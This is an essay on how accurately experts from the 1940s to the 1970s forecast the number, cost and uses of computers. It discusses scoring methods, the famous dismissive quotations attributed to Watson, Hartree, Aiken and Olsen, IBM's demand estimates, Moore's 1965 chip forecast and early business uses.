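# How accurately experts of the 1940s to 1970s forecast the spread and uses of computers

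## What counts as a forecast, and how can an old one be scored?

Between 1945 and 1979 the electronic computer grew from a handful of wartime machines into a product one person could buy. During those years engineers, company executives, economists and expert panels recorded hundreds of predictions about how many computers there would be, who would own them, what the machines would do and how they would change work. Most of these predictions concern diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through a population of users. Nearly all the forecast dates have now passed, so anyone can check the predictions. Checking them fairly requires some decisions in advance, starting with what the forecasters meant by a computer.

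### The machine and the experts

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Thousands worked in commerce, government and research, typically following written instructions with a desk calculator and scratch paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. By 1945 the word was starting to mean a machine, and the Bell Laboratories engineer George Stibitz wrote that year that he would call the people "operators" to avoid confusion (quoted in the preface to Ceruzzi's *Reckoners*, 1983). An expert who talked about computing machines in 1945 had in mind a single large installation that did arithmetic for scientists or the military.

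Ten years later the word meant an electronic machine, and businesses had just begun to buy one. Greenberger (1964), a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), dates the move into business to 1954 in *The Computers of Tomorrow*. That year General Electric took delivery of a UNIVAC computer in Louisville; until then users had applied computers almost exclusively to scientific calculation. In 1965 a computer was normally a mainframe, a large, expensive machine that served a whole organisation, which usually rented it. *Paul Ceruzzi*, an author page of the magazine *Invention & Technology*, mentions a roomful of equipment that rented for thirty thousand dollars a month in the 1960s. By 1975 the word also covered the minicomputer, a smaller machine that a laboratory or department could run for itself, and the first personal computers, whose arrival Ceruzzi (1998),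 in *A history of modern computing*, places between 1972 and 1977. So someone who said in 1950 that few households would ever want a computer was talking about a room full of equipment, and scoring that remark against laptops would test a different claim.

The experts were a mixed group. Builders such as Stibitz knew what the machines could do but often had little idea who would pay for them. Sellers knew their customers but had a commercial interest in what they told the press. Economists and government statisticians cared about productivity and employment. In the 1960s, professional forecasters at research institutes such as the RAND Corporation and the Hudson Institute joined them.

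### Five kinds of forecast, three stages of arrival

In *Forecasting the Internet*, a 2002 study of old predictions, Book and Frontani reserve the word "forecast" for a statement made with some kind of model and with special attention to time, and call the rest "predictions". Their definition would exclude most of the postwar record, so it is more practical to count as a forecast any recorded statement about the future of computing that a later observer could check.

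Such statements can concern the number of computers, their cost, their uses, their social effects, and the date by which something will happen. A single sentence can cover all five, as in this invented example: "By 1975 five thousand American hospitals will keep patient records on computers renting for under a thousand dollars a month, and will need half as many clerks." Each part needs its own score, because the forecast could be right about the use and wrong about everything else.

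A forecast's score also depends on what counts as happening. A device can work in a laboratory, be on sale, or be in widespread use, meaning that most of its intended users have adopted it. Donald Schon, who headed a US government task force on technological forecasting in 1966, made nearly the same distinction between invention, innovation (the introduction of a product into use) and diffusion in the *Daedalus* issue *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). He put the usual period of diffusion at fifteen to twenty years, so a scorer who switches from "on sale" to "widespread use" without saying so can make a perfect forecast appear to miss by two decades. A made-up forecast that "business will keep its accounts by computer in 1955" is true if one firm is enough, because General Electric's UNIVAC qualifies. If the rule is most firms, the forecast is badly wrong, since even in 1964 Greenberger could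 count only a little over twenty thousand computers in the whole United States. For a score to be usable, the scorer must choose the stage and the population of users before looking up the answer.

### Panels, medians and two measures of lateness

Some forecasts come from Delphi studies, in which organisers survey a group of experts in several rounds. After the first round, each expert sees the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. For each event, the organisers usually report the median and quartiles of the years by which the experts thought it had an even chance of having happened. RAND published a well-known Delphi study in 1964.

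Suppose eleven panellists say when most schools will have a computer, and answer 1968, 1970, 1970, 1972, 1973, 1975, 1978, 1980, 1985, 1990 and "never". The median is the sixth answer, 1975. The lower quartile is 1970 and the upper quartile 1985, so the middle half of the panel falls between those years. "Never" counts as the latest answer, whereas an ordinary average could not include it. The quartiles measure how much the panellists disagree, not how unsure each one was, and a panel can agree closely on the wrong year.

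Two numbers describe how far off a forecast date was. The timing error is the year an event happened minus the year forecast, so a positive number means the forecast was too early. The stretch ratio is the number of years from the forecast to the event, divided by the number of years the forecaster expected. If a forecaster in 1960 predicted an event for 1970 and it happened in 1985, the timing error is 15 years and the stretch ratio is 25/10, or 2.5.

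Timing error and stretch ratio are both useful. A forecast made in 1960 for 1985 and realised in 2000 has a timing error of 15 years but a stretch ratio of only 1.6 (40 years divided by 25), which seems a fairer description of someone who was looking 25 years ahead. But the ratio can make small errors in short forecasts look large. An event expected in one year that takes three has a ratio of 3, even though the two-year delay may not have mattered to anyone.

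### Is coming true the right test?

Fred Charles Iklé, a social scientist, put this question to the forecasters of the 1960s in an essay in the same issue of Daedalus. He argued that truth alone is a poor standard, since many predictions that come true are trivial, useless or harmful, and that the right standard depends on what the prediction is for. He was mainly interested in "guiding predictions", which describe the consequences of different courses of action so that people can choose between them. He contrasted these with the guessing game, in which the subject hardly matters and the point is to find out who was right.

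Iklé considered one set of guiding predictions better than another if the future turns out more to our liking after we follow it. He conceded that nobody can normally apply this definition. A person who buys a Ford never learns how the Chrysler would have turned out, and a firm that ordered a mainframe in 1960 because of a magazine forecast never learned what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Scoring old computer forecasts is therefore closer to the guessing game than Iklé would have liked, because it can establish whether a statement came true but only rarely whether anyone was better off for believing it.

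Belief in a forecast can also change the outcome. Schon's example is the 1950s prediction of a shortage of scientists and engineers, which seems to have drawn so many students into graduate school that a surplus followed. Scoring it simply as wrong would be a bit unfair to the forecasters.

Iklé also separated the prediction of data (employment figures, the performance of computers) from the prediction of what those data will mean to people at the time, and he thought that committees on the social impact of technology were weak at both. A forecast that computers will destroy privacy can't be scored until someone defines what would count as destroying it. He also noticed that forecasters pick their topics from recent worries. In his view, the agenda of the Commission on the Year 2000, the group of American scholars behind the issue, was almost identical to President Johnson's "Great Society"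 programme, announced the year before. This affects scoring because only the forecasts people made can be scored, so if nobody forecast some major use of computers, the omission doesn't lower anyone's score.

### What distorts a scorecard

The forecasts people remember are an unrepresentative sample. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission, observed in *Daedalus* that people forget the predicted gadgets that never appeared, such as a newspaper that would come out of the television set, and that startling claims that do come true soon look ordinary. People keep repeating the quotable blunders, above all that of the expert who saw no future for computers. But for decades, starting with Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* in 1949, most writers presented the computer as a force about to transform society, according to an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal.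 The famous quotations therefore probably give the wrong impression of whether forecasters more often overestimated or underestimated computers.

The record also leaves out forecasts by people who lacked access to print. Book and Frontani cite a study in which high school seniors anticipated the success of technologies about as well as industry experts did, but nobody published the seniors' forecasts. To counter selective memory, Book and Frontani chose the publications and the period first, then collected every prediction they found there, which gave them 244 statements about the internet from 1993 to 1995.

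Vague wording protects a forecaster from failure. Schon noted that when a technical trend departs from the extrapolated curve, the forecaster can always say that the curve plotted the wrong quantity. Generous margins have a similar effect, so two correct forecasts may have differed greatly in how likely they were to be wrong. Schon thought a five-year forecast for synthetic fibres had a high chance of landing within 15 per cent, and a ten-year forecast for computer-controlled production equipment a much smaller chance.

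Most lists of old predictions also lack a baseline. A success rate of 60 per cent means little unless we know how well a simple rule, such as "the next ten years will continue the trend of the last ten", would have done on the same questions.

The easiest distortion to miss comes from events that have not happened yet. Suppose ten forecasts were made in 1960 for 1970, and six came true in 1975. A scorer working in 1980 averages the timing errors of those six and reports 5 years. If the other four events then arrive in 2000, the true average is 15 years, because the 1980 figure left out the worst forecasts. The median is less affected, provided the scorer keeps unrealised events in the list as "later than today". An event forecast in 1960 for 1970 that had still not happened by 2026 has a timing error of at least 56 years and a stretch ratio of at least 6.6, and a scorer can rank it on that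 basis without knowing the final figure.

### A worked case: Vannevar Bush's calculating machines

Few people in 1945 were more expert than Vannevar Bush. At MIT in 1931 he had built the differential analyser, a large mechanical machine for solving equations, and during the war he directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated some six thousand scientists. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), a long article on the future of information published in *The Atlantic Monthly* that July, included two paragraphs on the "advanced arithmetical machines of the future". In the same magazine in 1964, Greenberger reduced those paragraphs to six features, compared them with the computers of the day, and called the result "a virtual bull's-eye".

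Greenberger judged the predictions right "in a functional sense", and the verdict is fair by that standard. But it lacks a baseline of what machines could already do. The Harvard Mark I, which IBM built for the physicist Howard Aiken, was publicly dedicated in the summer of 1944, a year before Bush's article, and the press reported the details. *Reckoners* describes it as a general-purpose calculator that took its sequence of operations from punched paper tape. Columbia University's *The IBM Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator* lists a card punch among its parts and gives its addition time as a third of a second.

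| Feature on Greenberger's list | Harvard Mark I, 1944 | Computers of 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical in nature | Yes (electromechanical) | Yes (electronic) |
| Far more versatile than accounting machines | Yes | Yes |
| Readily adapted to many operations | Yes, by changing the tape | Yes |
| Controlled by instructions | Yes, on paper tape | Yes, held in memory |
| Exceedingly fast in complex computation | No, about three additions a second | Yes, up to millions of operations a second |
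| Results recorded in reusable form | Yes, on punched cards | Yes |

Bush scores six out of six if each feature only had to exist by 1964, but one out of six if we also require that no working machine had it when he wrote. A prediction of more machines like the one at Harvard, only much faster, would have matched the whole list.

Bush also gave a number for speed, "100 times present speeds, or more". In February 1946 the War Department (1946) announced ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 14th* credits it with 5,000 operations a second, a thousand times the speed of its contemporaries, while *Reckoners* puts the advantage over electromechanical machines at about 500 times. Bush's figure was correct within seven months if he meant it as a minimum, but if he meant it as a best guess, it was too low by a factor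 of five or ten almost immediately, and by a factor of thousands in 1964. The words "or more" allow either reading. "Present speeds" is also ambiguous, because Bush's previous sentence is about physicists' counters that registered 100,000 pulses a second. A hundred times that would be ten million a second, which Greenberger's "up to millions" does not clearly reach.

Greenberger acknowledged that Bush had left out electronic logic, magnetic-core memory, transistors and, above all, the stored program. Bush's machine took its instructions from "a control card or film". A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same fast memory as its data, so it can switch tasks without rewiring and can even alter its own instructions. Greenberger excused the omission on the grounds that John von Neumann described the idea in 1946, after Bush's article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy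 dates von Neumann's report to May 1945, two months before the article, though few people had read it by then.

Bush imagined a separate device for each job: an arithmetical machine for business and statistics, equation solvers for scientists, a logic machine, a rapid selector for files, and the memex, a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm and let the owner link one item to another. He expected a large market for the arithmetical machines but "no extensive market" for advanced analysis, whose machines would appear first among scientists "and in small numbers". Instead, general-purpose computers took over all of these jobs as programs. By the time anyone could check his forecast about the number of analysis machines, they were no longer a separate kind of machine to count.

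Bush stayed close to existing parts because, he wrote, "prophecy based on extension of the known has substance". He also warned that unknown means might turn up any day, as the vacuum tube had. This approach worked well for predicting what machines would do and poorly for predicting how they would do it. Fifty years later, the University of Houston's radio series on engineering gave yet another verdict, that Bush was stunningly right in the big picture and wrong only in favouring analog machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft, over digital ones. That criticism fits the photographic memex better than the arithmetical machine, which Bush described as counting pulses and punching cards.

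Other people's summaries also make the record less reliable. In its condensed version of Bush's article, *Life* magazine promised readers in 1945 a world in which "man-made machines will start to think", although Bush himself had written that mature thought has no mechanical substitute.

He gave no dates for any of these machines, so neither the timing error nor the stretch ratio can be calculated for them. Another of his ideas was a typewriter that would take dictation, for which "the elements are all present". Dictation software for ordinary offices went on general sale in the 1990s. The forecast was about forty years too early if he meant the 1950s, but correct if he meant only that such a machine would exist some day.

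## How many computers did experts expect, and did they really say five?

Bush expected the most advanced calculating machines to appear "in small numbers", but he never gave a figure. Four other people are famous for dismissive forecasts. In the usual stories, Thomas Watson of IBM predicted a world market for five computers, Howard Aiken thought a handful would be enough for the United States, the physicist Douglas Hartree thought three would be enough for Britain, and in 1977 Ken Olsen, who ran a computer company, saw no reason for anyone to have one at home. Of the four, only Hartree seems to have made a forecast as bad as its reputation, and the evidence for it comes from recollections.

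### Watson's five computers

The line is usually quoted as "I think there is a world market for about five computers" and dated 1943, but the wording, date and speaker vary. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reproduces a version dated 1958. Virginia Tech's *Prediction Problems* credits a "Thomas A. Watson" with thinking that five machines will meet the world's needs for the foreseeable future. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, attributes the line to Thomas Watson Jr. rather than his father, though the son spent 1943 in the Army Air Forces. The earliest record Shapiro had found was in *Facts and Fallacies*, a collection of misguided predictions published in 1981, 38 years after the supposed remark. The IEEE Computer Society prints the line in its biography of the elder Watson and marks it "probably apocryphal".

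IBM thinks the line is a garbled version of something Watson Jr. told its stockholders on April 28, 1953. In the passage, which Shapiro quotes, he said IBM had expected orders for five machines when it took a paper plan for its 701 computer to about twenty potential customers, but got orders for 18. In this account, five was the number of orders IBM expected from one sales trip for one model, a scientific machine that rented for about $16,000 a month according to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*.

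IBM's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has shown how a 1953 remark about eighteen orders turned into a 1943 remark about the whole world.

Some people accept the quotation and defend it. In a talk printed in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, Gordon Bell, who for many years ran research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), called it a great prediction because it held for about ten years. If Watson did say it, ten years is about right. Nobody sold computers in 1943, deliveries of the UNIVAC began in 1951, and by the end of 1952 IBM alone had more than five orders.

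### One machine for the whole country

The British estimates are better documented. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, said it was "very possible" that one machine would be enough for all the problems the whole country would bring it, Sciencebase reports. That February, Alan Turing had presented the laboratory's executive committee with a design for an electronic computer, priced at £11,200. Darwin was probably thinking of that machine, run as a national computing service. By 1950, four years after his estimate, Britain had three working computers.

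Hartree knew those three machines well. In 1934 he had built Britain's first differential analyser, a copy of Bush's equation-solving machine, from Meccano, a children's construction toy. Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett*, a reminiscence by a child of one of Hartree's students, reproduces an account by a visitor who asked his opinion. Hartree told the visitor that the computers at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do "all the calculations that would ever be needed in this country", and that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one.

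The account is usually credited to Vivian Bowden, who published it in *American Scientist* in 1970. Around 1950 the electronics firm Ferranti had hired Bowden to find out whether it could sell computers, and he later claimed to have been the first computer salesman in the world, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Bertram Vivian Bowden*. His account calls for some caution, because a salesman's story is more impressive if the leading expert told him at the start that he had no customers. But the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* gives a second version, in which Hartree lists the same three sites in 1950 and adds, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." The two versions differ on Scotland but agree on nearly everything else, so Hartree probably did say something of the kind.

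Hartree's estimate proved wrong almost at once, partly because of his own work. J. Lyons, a British catering company, built a commercial version of the Cambridge computer and called it LEO. The LEO Computers Society describes it as the first computer used for business. After Hartree died, Lyons named the headquarters of its computer subsidiary Hartree House in recognition of his contribution.

Simple arithmetic could lead an expert to such a low number. A person with a desk calculator might manage 500 multiplications a day. The IBM 701 of 1952 could do about 2,000 a second, or 57.6 million in eight hours. Early computers spent roughly nine-tenths of their time reading cards and printing, which cuts the figure to about 5.8 million, the daily output of more than eleven thousand people. Human computers numbered in the thousands. An expert who counted only the arithmetic people were already doing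 would conclude that a country needed one machine, or three if the universities wanted their own. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the calculations that nobody was doing because they cost too much, and work such as payrolls, bills and files that nobody thought of as calculation.

### What Aiken meant

Aiken, the Harvard physicist behind the Mark I, is supposed to have made the same mistake about the United States. The number attributed to him varies even more than Watson's. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found versions with a dozen for the world, eight or ten for the United States, six, and even two or three. I. Bernard Cohen, a historian of science who had known Aiken at Harvard, confirmed from documents that Aiken did once say one or two computers would suffice, but only for one special kind of use, and concluded that the remark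 was less wrong than it looks.

Other evidence about Aiken partly supports Cohen's reading. In *Computing's Cranky Pioneer*, a review of Cohen's biography of Aiken, the Harvard computer scientist Lewis says that Aiken cared most about mathematical work but encouraged his students to try linguistics and business applications. Aiken also expected computers to shrink and to spread into every field. These views are hard to reconcile with a belief that the nation needed two computers.

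Aiken did make an error about design, though. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, a short article on the economist Nathan Rosenberg's views, mentions a Harvard physicist, almost certainly Aiken, who said in 1956 that he would be surprised if department stores could ever do their billing on a machine developed for solving differential equations. In the fuller wording that historians usually quote, he says it would be an amazing coincidence if the logic of a machine for differential equations matched the logic of one for making out department-store bills. He expected stores to need a different kind of computer, rather than none. This was already out of date by 1956, because General Electric had been running business work on a UNIVAC for two years. Bush had assumed much the same when he imagined a separate device for each job. According to Lewis, Aiken also rejected the stored program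 outright, the feature that lets one machine do both kinds of work.

### Olsen and the computer in the home

Olsen, the president of DEC, is said to have told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". These details come from *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 book by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. Garson O'Toole, who runs the Quote Investigator website, followed the book's footnote and found that Cerf and Navasky had the line from David Ahl, in a 1982 interview (*Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, 2016). Shapiro had looked for any trace of the remark from 1977, including in *Time* magazine, which supposedly printed it, and had found nothing.

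Ahl had worked at DEC and had once proposed that the company sell a personal computer. O'Toole quotes a 1984 account, based on Ahl's memory, of a meeting where Olsen said he could see no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home, and Ahl realised that his proposal had failed. Ahl may have heard Olsen say the same thing twice, or he may have merged a private meeting with a public speech. In a later message, O'Toole (2017) thanked other researchers for finding further citations in the magazine *Creative Computing* and one from July 1982. But Ahl founded *Creative Computing*, so those citations may also lead back to him.

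Bell, who worked under Olsen in 1977, also says that Olsen predicted there would be no market for home computers. Bell may have been repeating the line rather than remembering the speech itself, because he was talking in the late 1990s, when the line was already famous. In the same talk he repeated Watson's forecast of five computers as fact.

In 2000 Olsen told the management scholar Edgar Schein that the usual interpretation of his remark was ridiculous. He said that he had computers at home almost from the start and that his wife played Scrabble on them. He said he had objected to a computer that ran the household, so that anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to report it to keep the meal plan accurate. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this explanation and classifies the quotation as a legend.

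That verdict seems a bit too kind to Olsen. He gave his explanation 23 years later, after his company had lost out to the personal computer, and his remarks from the early 1980s count against it. O'Toole's message and a reply in the same thread quote two of these remarks from search excerpts, which nobody in the discussion had checked in print. In 1982 Olsen said that home computers were sitting "in closets unused". In 1983 he told *Business Week* that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and needed more than one person on the system.

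The *Business Week* remark is just outside the period, but it is a much better forecast to score than Olsen's famous 1977 remark because it names a market and gives a reason. It was wrong, since local networks soon let personal computers share files. Olsen's remark can't be scored without knowing which machine he meant, and the only evidence for that is his own late testimony.

### What IBM actually expected

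IBM's internal estimates have had less attention than the quotations. In 1949, according to Rosenberg, the company expected ten to fifteen orders for the computer. It already knew that some businesses wanted computers. Two years earlier J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the designers of ENIAC, had signed a contract to sell a UNIVAC to the Prudential insurance company, and the elder Watson was furious, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. But he thought giant computers and IBM's punched-card machines belonged to separate worlds, as his son later wrote, so he did not expect computers to take customers from the punched-card business.

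The low figure was also a fair reading of who was paying. The US military financed most of the early machines, directly or indirectly, and *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, describes the commercial market on which Eckert and Mauchly were betting as not yet in existence. *Business Week* looked back in 1963 and put the prevailing opinion of 1950 at eight or ten giant "electronic brains" for everybody. (That, again, is a recollection thirteen years old.)

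IBM changed its mind because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Two of its managers, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, studied what the defence agencies needed and recommended a general-purpose scientific computer. They thought they could find customers for thirty. The machine was first called the Defense Calculator and became the 701. Costs ran over and IBM had to double the monthly rent, but the customers stayed, which amazed Watson Jr. According to IBM's history of the product, the company had ten orders one month after it announced the machine in April 1952, and some months later it had nearly twenty. IBM eventually built 19, and Columbia University's page lists national laboratories, the Weather Bureau, aircraft manufacturers and companies such as General Electric among the customers.

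So IBM's planners were at first too optimistic about the 701, the machine behind the "five computers" story. The estimates of five and thirty do not necessarily conflict, because the first covered a single round of visits and the second covered the whole market. The estimate of thirty is therefore the right one for judging how well IBM forecast demand for the 701.

IBM greatly underestimated demand for its next machine, the 650, introduced in July 1953. The 650 was slower and rented for less than $4,000 a month. The Computer History Museum says IBM first expected to sell 50 but produced nearly 2,000.

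The last column of the table below is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low. Where the forecast was a range, the outcome is divided by its upper end.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1949: orders for computers | 10–15 | About 2,000 of the 701 and 650 alone | Over 130 |
| Birkenstock and Hurd, about 1950: customers for the 701 | 30 | 19 built | 0.6 |
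| IBM, before its sales trip: orders for the 701 | 5 | 18 | 3.6 |
| IBM, about 1953: sales of the 650 | 50 | Nearly 2,000 | About 40 |
| RCA, 1968: computers in the United States by 2000 | 220,000 | 45 million by 1989 | Over 200 |

The score in the 1949 row is the least certain because the forecast has no end date, and the score would be much better if IBM meant only the next three or four years. The two 701 forecasts can be compared most directly with their outcomes, and they were also the most accurate.

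The comparison between the 701 and the 650 is probably the most informative in the table. IBM found about a hundred times as many customers for the 650, at about a quarter of the rent. Price can't have been the only reason, because the 650 also suited firms that already used punched cards and did not want to jump straight to a large computer, according to a 1965 article in the trade magazine *Datamation* that History of Computer Communications quotes. But IBM's planners knew only about demand near the 701's price, from a customer list made up largely of laboratories and defence contractors, so they had almost no basis for predicting what an insurance office would do at $4,000 a month.

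### Were the experts pessimists?

IBM's estimates suggest that the profession kept expecting too little, but published forecasts give a different impression. Steven Schnaars of the City University of New York and his doctoral student Sergio Carvalho read the published record from the mid-1940s to 1964 and found that forecasts were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho wanted to decide between two common views: that nobody foresaw the potential of computers, and that market forecasts are usually far too optimistic. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises their 2004 paper.

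Schnaars and Carvalho open with the 1943 forecast of five computers attributed to Watson and end by calling it a misleading guide to expert opinion. They offer a fairer example from Watson Jr., who said about twenty years later that there seemed to be no real limit to the industry's growth. They concluded that experts failed to see how computers would change people's lives only before 1950. After that, expectations soared, and the forecasts held up because sales soared too.

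Schnaars and Carvalho's result fits IBM's figures for the 1940s but not for the 1950s, when IBM forecast only 50 sales of the 650 in the middle of the wildly optimistic phase. The likeliest explanation is that a magazine writer who predicted an electronic office lost nothing if it failed to arrive, while an IBM planner who ordered parts for 2,000 machines and sold 50 would have had to explain it. The published record therefore mostly contains the enthusiasts' forecasts, and Schnaars and Carvalho's result is best taken as a finding about what people said in print.

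On this account, the enthusiasts were also lucky. The IT History Society's writer argues that wildly optimistic forecasts are foolish for most products and only occasionally come true, and gives the example of AT&T, which greatly overestimated demand for its video telephone and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones. If the optimists of 1955 would have written the same articles about any exciting new machine, their success with computers is not much evidence of skill.

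Forecasts did not stay as realistic as they were in 1958. According to History of Computer Communications, General Electric projected in the late 1960s that by 1970 three-quarters of all computers would support time-sharing, which lets many users share one machine at once. Most computers in 1970 did not support it.

### Twenty thousand, 220,000 or 45 million?

The United States had about ten computers in 1950, a few hundred in 1955 and about five thousand in 1960. Greenberger's count for 1964 was a little over twenty thousand. The number grew by roughly 80 per cent a year from 1955 to 1960 and by about 40 per cent a year from 1960 to 1964, so a forecaster in the mid-1960s who knew these figures had good reason to expect growth to slow further.

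RCA, the electronics company, seems to have reasoned this way. In 1968 it forecast that the country would have up to 220,000 computers in 2000, a figure that Virginia Tech's page describes as optimistic for its time. Even if there were no more computers in 1968 than Greenberger counted, reaching 220,000 by 2000 would have required growth of less than 8 per cent a year. The same page gives an estimate of 45 million computers for 1989, more than 200 times RCA's figure for 2000.

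The evidence for the RCA forecast is thin. The Virginia Tech page cites no RCA document for it and lists it with two apocryphal remarks, Watson's about five computers and a US Patent Office director's that everything inventable had been invented. The RCA figure is oddly specific, which is some reason to believe it, since invented quotations tend to use round or comic numbers. The forecast is probably genuine, but its exact wording and year are uncertain.

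If the RCA forecast is genuine, it was wrong because the forecasters assumed that a computer would always be a large, expensive device that needed a skilled operator. The page compares it with a forecast by Mercedes-Benz around 1900 that world demand for cars would never exceed one million because there would not be enough chauffeurs. The Mercedes forecasters assumed that a car would always need a trained driver. Given those assumptions, both numbers were sensible and possibly even generous.

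That makes the RCA forecast hard to score. If "computer" keeps its 1968 meaning, 220,000 may well have been too high, because the country never had anything like 45 million mainframes. If the word means whatever people call a computer when the forecast is scored, 220,000 was far too low. The definition became a problem well before the personal computer. DEC's PDP-8, a minicomputer that went on sale in 1965, eventually sold about fifty thousand units, more than twice the national stock of the year before. Most ran instruments or production lines or sat in laboratories, where a 1960 census of computers would not have looked for them. By 1980 several companies had sold personal computers in the hundreds of thousands, and any total for that year depends mainly on whether they count. If the microprocessors in cars and washing machines count too, the figure for 2000 runs into the billions.

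For this reason, a forecast of the number of computers in use is best scored twice, once by the forecaster's definition of a computer and once by the later definition. RCA's forecast passes or nearly passes the first test and fails the second. Only the second test mattered to RCA, because a manufacturer wants to know what people will buy, whatever they call it. RCA left the computer business in 1971.

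### Chips and prices

Forecasts of the parts inside computers were much more accurate. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, the director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short article in the trade magazine *Electronics* about integrated circuits, which have many components on one chip of silicon. Moore found that the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least had been doubling about every year and had reached roughly 60. He extended the trend for ten more years, which multiplies the number by about 1,000, and predicted 65,000 components per chip for 1975.

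How close Moore came depends on which chip is used for comparison. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a 1997 essay by Bell and the computer scientist Jim Gray, describes the number of transistors per chip as doubling every year until about 1972 and every eighteen months after that. Starting from 64 in 1965, this gives about 8,200 in 1972 and 32,800 in 1975, half of Moore's figure. The curve passes 65,000 in the middle of 1976, about a year and a half late, for a stretch ratio of about 1.15. Moore later said that the industry had managed nine doublings in the ten years, not ten.

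The forecast looks less accurate when measured against ordinary memory chips. Bell and Gray date the 4K chip, which held 4,096 bits, to 1975 and the 16K chip to 1978. Each bit needs at least a transistor and a capacitor, so these chips had somewhat more than 8,000 and 33,000 components. Memory chips reached 65,000 only with the next generation, around 1981. By this measure the timing error is about six years and the stretch ratio is 1.6. The industry had still achieved seven of the ten forecast doublings by 1975, a rise of more than a hundredfold. By comparison, IBM's planners missed by a factor of 40 on a single product that was already designed.

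Moore used the simplest method available, which was to assume that the next ten years would continue the trend of the last few. Experts who departed from it did worse. Bell said in a 1972 talk at MIT that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off, but more than 25 years later they were still doubling every eighteen months. He explains that engineers worked on three-year product cycles, and he could see only the two generations then being planned. He didn't know how progress would continue after 1978, but he had no argument that it would stop.

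In 1969 a Delphi panel for the US Naval Supply Command expected punched-card readers to peak at 1,500 cards a minute in 1974, apparently unaware that faster ones were already on sale.

Bell's price forecasts were more accurate. In 1975 he predicted that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, which then cost a million dollars, would sell for $8,000 in 1997, and that a single-user machine with 64 kilobytes, something like a calculator or an electronic organiser, would sell for $100. The first forecast implied a fall of about 20 per cent a year, the same rate that Bell and Gray give for fully configured systems. They report that both predictions came true. That is right if the prices were upper limits, but $8,000 was too high as a best guess, because an ordinary home computer in 1997 cost about $2,000 and usually had more than eight megabytes.

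By his own account, Bell did not foresee that making computers in high volume would cut their prices further, or that the industry would come to sell a hundred million personal computers a year. He had predicted a $100 computer and an $8,000 one while he was head of development at a company that could have built either.

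## Which uses in offices, banks, schools and hospitals did they foresee?

Bell could forecast what a computer would cost in 1997 without knowing what most buyers would do with it. Other forecasters listed uses instead. One of the earliest long lists is in *Giant Brains*, the 1949 book by Edmund Berkeley, who knew office work from having been an actuary at Prudential, an insurance company that signed an early contract for a UNIVAC.

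### Berkeley's thinking machines

Berkeley imagined machines that would suit organisations: one that would read characters off paper and retype them, one that would take dictation, a library that would find and copy pages on request, and a "weather brain". He also listed machine translation. He gave no dates, so a scorer can only check whether each machine arrived and how long it took.

Berkeley described a reading machine in some detail. Fifteen light sensors would watch a small grid, and the machine could tell an A from an H by checking whether the middle spot of the top row was dark. He wanted it because companies with punched-card equipment employed large staffs who did nothing but read papers and punch cards. He expected the machine to read printed characters first and handwriting later. *Reader's Digest* installed a commercial reader in the mid-1950s to turn typed sales reports into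 punched cards, and US postal machines began reading handwritten addresses in large numbers in the late 1990s. He had the order right, but the two steps came about forty years apart.

Berkeley wrote a timetable for the weather brain. A thousand stations would report at 8 a.m., the machine would start calculating at 8:15, and every newspaper and airport would have the forecast by 8:50. American government meteorologists began issuing computed forecasts routinely in 1955, six years after the book, but for the first few years they were no better than hand-drawn ones. Berkeley also expected the machine to tell people when and where to intervene to turn storms aside, which has not happened.

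Berkeley's choices show what an informed person thought a machine could do with information, but they give little idea of what firms would pay for, since the first business customers wanted more mundane uses.

### What the first business users got

In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told colleagues at a meeting that the coming changes would go far beyond those brought by printing. He said the first competitor in each industry to work in milliseconds would "run rings around his competition", and that few businesses could risk giving such a rival a five-year lead. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the speech in *We Have Never Been Digital*.

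General Electric's UNIVAC in Louisville, delivered the following year, was the first test. The company chose to use it for payroll, scheduling of materials and stock, orders and billing, and cost accounting. According to Haigh, early installations of this kind almost always disappointed their owners. They needed more staff than planned, took longer to get running and were less flexible. Firms had hoped for an administrative revolution but got "data processing", a mixture of the new machines with the punched cards, staff and habits they already had.

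Hundreds of companies bought computers anyway, before anyone had established that they were worth the money. Worthington's argument explains why, since a manager who believed that a rival might get five years ahead had a reason to buy even if the savings were doubtful. Haigh argues that shared visions like this helped bring computers into offices, so the forecast contributed to the spread it described.

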